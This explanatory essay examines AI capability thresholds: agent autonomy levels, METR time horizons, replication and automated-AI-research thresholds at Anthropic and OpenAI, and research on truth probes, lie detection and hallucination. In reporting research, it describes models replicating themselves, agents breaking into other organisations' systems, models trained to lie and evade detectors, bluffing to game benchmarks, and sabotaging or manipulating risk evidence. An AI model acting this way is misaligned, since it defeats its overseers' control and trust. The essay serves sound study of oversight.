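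The difference between levels 4 and 5 can be small in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Users may also approve requests without reading them. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the user reads only one in ten carefully. A harmful action then gets through about every 11 days, compared with every ten days if the agent needed no approval.

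Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then gradually add human help until it succeeded. This could give a misleading result for an agent that never asks for help and gets the task wrong. Its failure would rule out level 5, but nobody would be supervising it in use.

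*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels as part of a scheme for rating risk, and cites the driving scale as a precedent for basing regulation on levels. But the vehicles on that scale all do the same job, with hazards that people know fairly well, whereas level 5 agents might do jobs as different as sorting holiday photographs and running a bank's payments.

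A useful threshold therefore has to combine autonomy with access and ability, as Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings does. At this threshold, Anthropic expects developers to need measures such as restricting what the AI can access inside the company and reviewing its code. Both measures reduce autonomy in one of the senses above without making the model less capable.

### How long a task a model can finish

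The time horizon measures ability, but people often take it for a measure of autonomy. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As the human time for most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the experts' successful attempts. The curve that it fits to each model's results can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a 30-minute task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task.

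The same model has a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 1.2 minutes. The shop would probably want something like 99% reliability before letting the agent install repairs without asking. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced employee might need much less time. METR's standard tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically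 valuable work, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR-style estimates. He compared these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, he calculated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes for work at Google.

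The gap may be smaller than that. Naam derived the METR-style horizons from scores on a general capability index instead of measuring them. Critics also pointed out that if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% success, however able it was. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-day horizon can do a day's office work.

A model's time horizon also doesn't reflect whether it needs human approval to act, what systems it can access, or what aims it pursues. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and it would have been the same whether or not users let the model install code it had written.

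### The autonomous replication threshold

Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself onto other computers and obtains the money or computing power to keep running without human help. It requires ability, access, an aim and a lack of effective supervision. The aim could come from a person or from the model.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made early signs of this ability a threshold. If a model succeeded at half of a set list of test tasks, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. This threshold was more exact than most that companies use today. In October 2024, however, Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint, saying that the ability at that level did not require stricter safeguards. The new checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would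 not automatically trigger the safeguards.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a model can complete half of a list of laboratory tasks much more easily than it can keep running on the internet while people try to shut it down. The original threshold was easy to measure but probably too low for the response attached to it. A company can also use this kind of reasoning to loosen a rule just as its models approach it, and the best protection against that is to set a higher threshold at the same time. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no separate entry for replication. The closest entry, on misaligned AI, is mainly about sabotage inside AI companies.

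Models have since passed the checkpoint's range, at least on METR's tasks at 50% reliability. GPT-5 was near the bottom of the range in August 2025. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was above it, at about 12 hours by Cotra's figure, though the margin of error reaches down to 5.3 hours.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as its own category, and the highest level included a model that could survive and replicate in the outside world. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to its research categories, which have no binding thresholds. Neither company has therefore promised to stop or add safeguards at a specific level of replication ability.

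The UK government's AI Security Institute concluded in April 2025 that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved in replication but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. Later that year, it reported that success rates on its simplified replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so they would presumably do better. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also showed that agents can get into other organisations' computers. But to replicate, a model would have to obtain its own weights, which developers can guard closely, and find suitable chips to run them on. None of these results shows that a model can complete the whole process while people are trying to stop it.

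### How much independence people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong.

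The agent usually worked for only about 45 seconds before it stopped or someone interrupted it. The longest turns were getting longer, however. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that people were choosing to give the agent more independence and that the models could already have handled more than they were getting. (These minutes are not comparable with time horizons. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, 45 minutes of its work would take the person three hours.)

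Anthropic also looked at the actions that agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. About 80% of the actions appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a human approval step, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a million actions a day would include 8,000 irreversible ones. The figures are rough because Claude itself classified the actions and Anthropic can't see every check its customers use. They also cover only one company's models, and stronger models have come out since.

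Developers can make a rule depend on how they use a model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic's risk reports must cover, at a minimum, any internal model the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Someone still has to judge what counts as fully autonomous, such as whether an agent that asks a researcher one question a week qualifies.

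## The threshold for automated AI research

Since October 2024, Anthropic has given five definitions of the point at which AI takes over AI research or dramatically speeds it up. Each revision corrected a fault in the wording. Yet when the pace of the company's progress roughly doubled in 2026, even people who had studied the definition closely found it hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

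### Why faster AI research could be dangerous

The main worry is a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research and so produce still better models sooner. Improvements in software don't have to wait for new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI systems can do all of this research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

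Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next generations then take six months, three months and six weeks. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the one before, each one still takes 12 months.

Faster progress would leave less time to prepare for every other danger. A developer that expected two years between the first signs of a dangerous ability in biology and the ability itself might get only one. Anthropic also warns that by then AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments, so a system with dangerous goals could manipulate the evidence about itself.

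*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise. But it notes that experts disagree about how likely this is, and that some observers see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Five definitions in 21 months

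| Date | Main test of whether AI has crossed the line |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It can significantly advance AI development, by automating entry-level research or by dramatically accelerating progress |
| March 2025 | Lower level: it can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: it can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency |
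| February 2026 | It can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | It doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities |
| July 2026 | Progress doubles compared with two baselines, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

The first definition put two very different abilities under one threshold. A model that can do a junior researcher's work might speed up a laboratory only slightly. In March 2025, Anthropic therefore separated the two abilities and specified safeguards for each. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

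Within a year, the lower level had become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

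Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level test from its policy. The new definition depended on how fast AI was improving, so nobody had to decide whether a model was as good as a junior researcher. But the threshold also depended less on the model's own capability, because a company with plenty of chips for experiments might cross it with a model that would leave one with fewer chips well below it.

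Readers soon pointed out that "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a much lower threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. In that model, doubling the labour multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by the square root of two, or about 1.4. If algorithms account for half of overall progress and growth in computing power for the rest, overall progress becomes only about 1.2 times as fast.

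In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling overall progress. On its website, it described the change as minor, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

The July revision covered the case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. In the example above, each generation of models doubles the speed of research, but the next one still takes 12 months. Progress is much faster than it would be without AI, but no faster than the year before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold because, if other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, the trend might well continue without accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

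This decision fits Anthropic's purpose, but it means a laboratory could come to depend heavily on AI without crossing the threshold. If the other factors then stopped slowing research, progress could jump with AI already doing most of the work. A separate test covers part of this gap, since Anthropic also crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of five.

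The July wording was still in force in December 2026. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

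### Why doubled progress means 81 times

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these improve a model as much as nine times the computing power would have done alone. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81 times. More generally,

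effective scaleup in a year = 9^r

where r is the rate of progress compared with normal.

| Rate compared with normal | Effective scaleup in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times |
| 1.3 | 17 times |
| 1.9 | 65 times |
| 2 | 81 times |
| 3 | 729 times |

Reading "double" as twice the usual scaleup would put the threshold at an 18-fold scaleup, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In Cotra's model, researchers would need nine times as much labour for this. She puts the real requirement at perhaps ten times, because people use up the easy ideas faster when research speeds up. AI could therefore make researchers several times as productive well before Anthropic reached the threshold.

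### METR's assessment

In August 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was accelerating its research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models and had not asked to.

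METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

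When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of baseline also adds uncertainty. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is. Anthropic's definition avoids this problem by using the fastest sustained rate as the baseline, but that rate has to come from a period without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping a lot in 2025, METR's comparison understates AI's total effect.

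People outside the company would have had even more trouble applying the definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

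In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The average is surprisingly close to the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra calculated, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and her figure depends on rough assumptions.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is METR's figure, then progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI has therefore multiplied the rate by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. For AI to have doubled the rate at the same 80% share, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before.

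This calculation assumes that the causes add up, which may be wrong. But it shows that someone could accept all of METR's central estimates and still doubt that Anthropic had met its own definition. Others could reply that 80% is clearly a "substantial" share of a doubling, which is all the threshold requires. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

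The evidence is more favourable for the requirement that progress seem likely to accelerate further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent such acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check that finding because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

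Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could spread the danger that the threshold concerns. But the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

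### From "not yet" to "met"

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected in May that the survey was too small, that its framing and answer options were poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

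In its next risk report, on 14 August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low but with noticeably less conviction, and its models had become too good for its best task-based tests to be informative, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software.

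According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated in the public version of the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

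In Anthropic's example, a rate of 1.97 would mean a scaleup of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. No available method can distinguish the two. The public statement accurately gave the company's best guess, but readers could easily have concluded that the rate was still well short of the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is great.

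In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that month, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not relied on its observations of current models.

The July definition allows this, since the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. Acting on an expectation makes sense for an early warning, because waiting for proof could use up the time the warning was supposed to provide. But Anthropic never stated how confident it had to be. If it had needed only a reasonable chance that progress had doubled, the private report from August might have been enough.

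Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plans for this level include ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It promises to delay development as needed in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor that will soon have such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures.

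### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it has as much effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the company sustains that speed for several months.

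OpenAI's High level concerns how much AI helps researchers, a reading that Anthropic rejected in April 2026. In Cotra's model, an assistant that doubles what each researcher gets done makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The speed test for OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration. A company whose AI had doubled its rate of progress would therefore meet Anthropic's only threshold for automated research but fall between OpenAI's two levels.

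Comparing with 2024 gives OpenAI a fixed baseline, so it doesn't have to estimate how fast progress would be today without AI. It still has to decide how much of any speed-up its models caused, and what counts as a generation. Whether progress has sped up fivefold could easily depend on the measure. If a company's training loss began to fall six times as fast, for example, progress would have passed fivefold by that measure, even if new generations of models arrived no sooner.

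### Where the difficulty lay

Since April 2026, the wording has clearly distinguished faster researchers from faster progress, and since July it has been clear that meeting the threshold requires AI to do more than prevent a slowdown. Words such as "expect", "plausible" and "substantially" still leave a lot of room for judgement, and Anthropic could reduce it by stating probabilities.

That could not have removed the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's estimates run from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9, which is far beyond the threshold. Anthropic could deal with this better by setting several levels, spaced more widely than the likely errors, with a milder response at the lower ones. METR's main estimate would have been clearly above a level of 1.2 and clearly below a level of 4. Anthropic itself suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

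The rate of progress without AI is harder to estimate, because no company runs a second laboratory that doesn't use it. Anthropic could have some teams work without AI for a few weeks, but that would mostly measure those teams' productivity. It would not show how fast the whole company would have progressed after a year in which the absence of AI had changed how everyone planned, hired and chose experiments.

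The delay between August and November had more to do with who made the judgement. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decisions on its risk reports. The policy requires an outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has also been able to request a review since April 2026. Otherwise, Anthropic did not have to let anyone outside check its judgement that it was below the threshold. METR saw the private estimate because Anthropic chose to show it, and the public learned almost three months after the August report how close that estimate was to two.

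## Predicting text and judging what is true

The cheapest way to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold would be to ask it. But its answer is evidence only if it depends on what the model can really do. Some linguists and philosophers doubt that a language model's statements depend on the truth at all, for reasons that amount to this argument:

1. Training rewards likely text, not true text.
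2. A system acquires only what its training rewards.
3. Likely text is often false.
4. Therefore a model's statements express no view of what is true.

If the argument is right, a model's output "I can't break into this browser" shows the evaluator only that such sentences are common in similar contexts.

### Meaning and bullshit

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between the words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot give useful advice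 because it has never encountered either.

The octopus has seen only two people's messages. Developers train language models on far more text, including advice about bears, and current models answer such questions easily. Bender and Koller could reply that the models still mean nothing by their answers, since meaning as they define it requires an intention to communicate. They may be right, but a working cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it meant anything.

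A different version of the argument bears more directly on what models say about themselves. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that language models are indifferent to whether their output is true. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar misrepresents the facts, or his own beliefs about them, and so has to keep track of the truth, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and misrepresents his purpose in speaking.

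Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They think ChatGPT clearly produces at least the soft kind. They leave open whether it also produces the hard kind, because they are "not confident" that chatbots have any intentions at all. The charge of soft bullshit depends on whether the truth makes a difference to what a chatbot writes, which people can test without knowing what, if anything, goes on in its mind.

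### Does training reward only likely text?

Pretraining largely teaches a model to predict likely text, and likely text can be systematically false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to simple statements with whether they were true. For statements like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", the correlation was 0.85. For statements of the same kind containing "not", it was −0.63. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model rated "France" as the most probable country.

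After pretraining, however, developers also use reinforcement learning, often rewarding answers that a computer can check. A mathematical proof that looks plausible gets no reward if proof-checking software finds a gap in it, and models now write proofs that pass such checks. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text, so their argument does not cover models that have gone through this later training.

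In most subjects, though, no program can check the answer, so the reward depends on a person's or another model's judgment. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) warns that rewarding answers that look true can teach a model to write falsehoods that raters miss. The claim that training rewards something other than truth is therefore wrong for much of mathematics and programming, but still roughly right for questions that raters can't settle.

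### Can prediction require keeping track of facts?

The premise that a system acquires only what its training rewards is ambiguous, because training rewards outputs but also reinforces whatever helps produce them. Suppose the training text contains a million correct sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 81 million such pairs, so a model that memorised every example would still fail on nearly 99% of them, while one that had learned to add would get them all right. Training a model to predict the text therefore rewards learning to add, even if nobody specified addition as a goal.

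The text may also include children's homework, with characteristic mistakes. To predict it well, a model must predict the wrong answers too. The best predictor would track both the correct sum and the answer this particular writer is likely to give, and output whichever fits the context.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also argue, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that having prediction as its goal doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, because systems often have to track the truth to achieve other goals. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise argue that being trained to predict the next word doesn't rule out representing the world. Neither argument shows that any actual model tracks the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann regard that as a largely empirical question, which requires examining the model's internals.

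### Looking for truth inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small program that takes the activations for a statement and estimates whether the statement is true. If a probe works on many kinds of statement, the model's internal state must contain information about truth, even when its output is false.

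Burns and colleagues developed a way to find such a probe without telling it any correct answers. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and fed the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. They then adjusted the probe to minimise

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

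On ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them questions with wrong answers. Most models were unaffected. The accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. This suggests that the model still had the information needed to answer correctly when its output was wrong.

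But the probe may have found something other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give probabilities of 1 and 0 when the question contains the letter Z, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. It would score zero, the best possible, without having learned anything about the answers.

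The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the method finds them. It instead found whatever stood out most in the activations. In one test, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes should have learned whether each review was positive, but their accuracy on this task fell to 50%, and many detected perfectly which word had been added. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

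Training a probe on correct answers avoids this problem but can create another. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier probe of this kind, and it classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was only 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised that accuracy to just 52.6%. The probe had probably learned a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as whether the words in a statement belong together.

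Marks and Tegmark got better results with cleaner data and larger models. Probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some negated statements, so the models' activations must contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is.

Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations directly while a model was labelling statements as true or false. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels falsehoods as true as confidently as it does real truths. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the best probe direction scored 0.85. It scored 0.97 in the reverse test, which made the model label truths as false. The model's output therefore depended on the information the probe had found. A direction based on likely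 text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, which they could not fully explain. They used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) later explained part of the disagreement about negation. It found that probes trained on plain statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onward, but got negated statements almost exactly backwards until about the tenth. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Whether a probe seems to detect truth can therefore depend on which layer the researcher chose.

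Even a good probe makes too many mistakes for some purposes. In *Social Priors* (2026), a probe fitted to Qwen3-32B was tested on new statements in 15 models and ranked true statements above false ones 94% to 100% of the time. But with false alarms limited to 1%, it typically detected only half of its targets.

Detecting falsehoods that a model has learned to tell is harder still. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something. Each score below is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

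| What the detector uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82. It had an advantage, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models believed the opposite of what they said. This problem is hard to avoid, since testing a lie detector requires some other way to establish what the model believes.

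Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code behind an earlier probe. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers the probe caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. They conclude that current detectors may help as one tool among several but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Developers could also make detection harder, deliberately or not. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the method the paper proposes.

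The probes seriously weaken the claim that models have nothing to do with truth. At least for simple statements, models contain information about what is true, and this information affects what they write. But nobody can yet read it reliably enough to verify a model's output when the model may have learned to hide something.

### Why models are confidently wrong

Models often state falsehoods with confidence, even if they contain information about truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this by what training and testing reward. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

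Pretraining is part of the explanation. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This share matters because it indicates how many other facts don't appear at all. The result holds even if every statement in the training data is true, but it assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and later training can change that calibration.

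Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points and "I don't know" earns none. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

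Taking points off for wrong answers changes the incentive:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score if 30% sure | Average score if 80% sure | Worth answering if more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% sure |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% sure |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% sure |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% sure |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust. They tried this on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. All four scored higher when they answered each question twice and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. This suggests that the models had usable information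 about their own uncertainty but did not act on it enough.

This account partly supports Hicks and colleagues. A model that guesses because guessing scores well is producing something a lot like bullshit. But so is a student who bluffs in an exam, and that student still has beliefs and knows which answers are guesses. So bullshit in a model's output doesn't show that the model lacks information about the truth, and may show only that the test rewarded bluffing.

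### When nobody can check the answer

Penalising wrong answers works only if the graders know which answers are wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines a case where they don't. In its example, a model predicts what security cameras will show, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine when it wasn't. The model may need to represent the tampering internally to predict the footage, and the problem is how to get it to report the tampering to people.

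Developers could train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about what is happening, and reward it for correct answers. The reporter could do well by reporting what the model's internal state indicates, or by predicting what a human who saw the footage would believe and giving that as its answer. Suppose people can check the answers for 10,000 scenes. In all of them, what people believe is true, so either method gets a perfect score. The two methods give different answers only when the footage fools people, and those are the cases in which the developers need an honest answer. If a few such scenes get into the training data with the wrong label, predicting what people believe will score higher than reporting the internal state.

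The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a reporter that only imitates a human would give the same answer whenever the footage looked the same. The center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. Its answers would then vary without being more honest.

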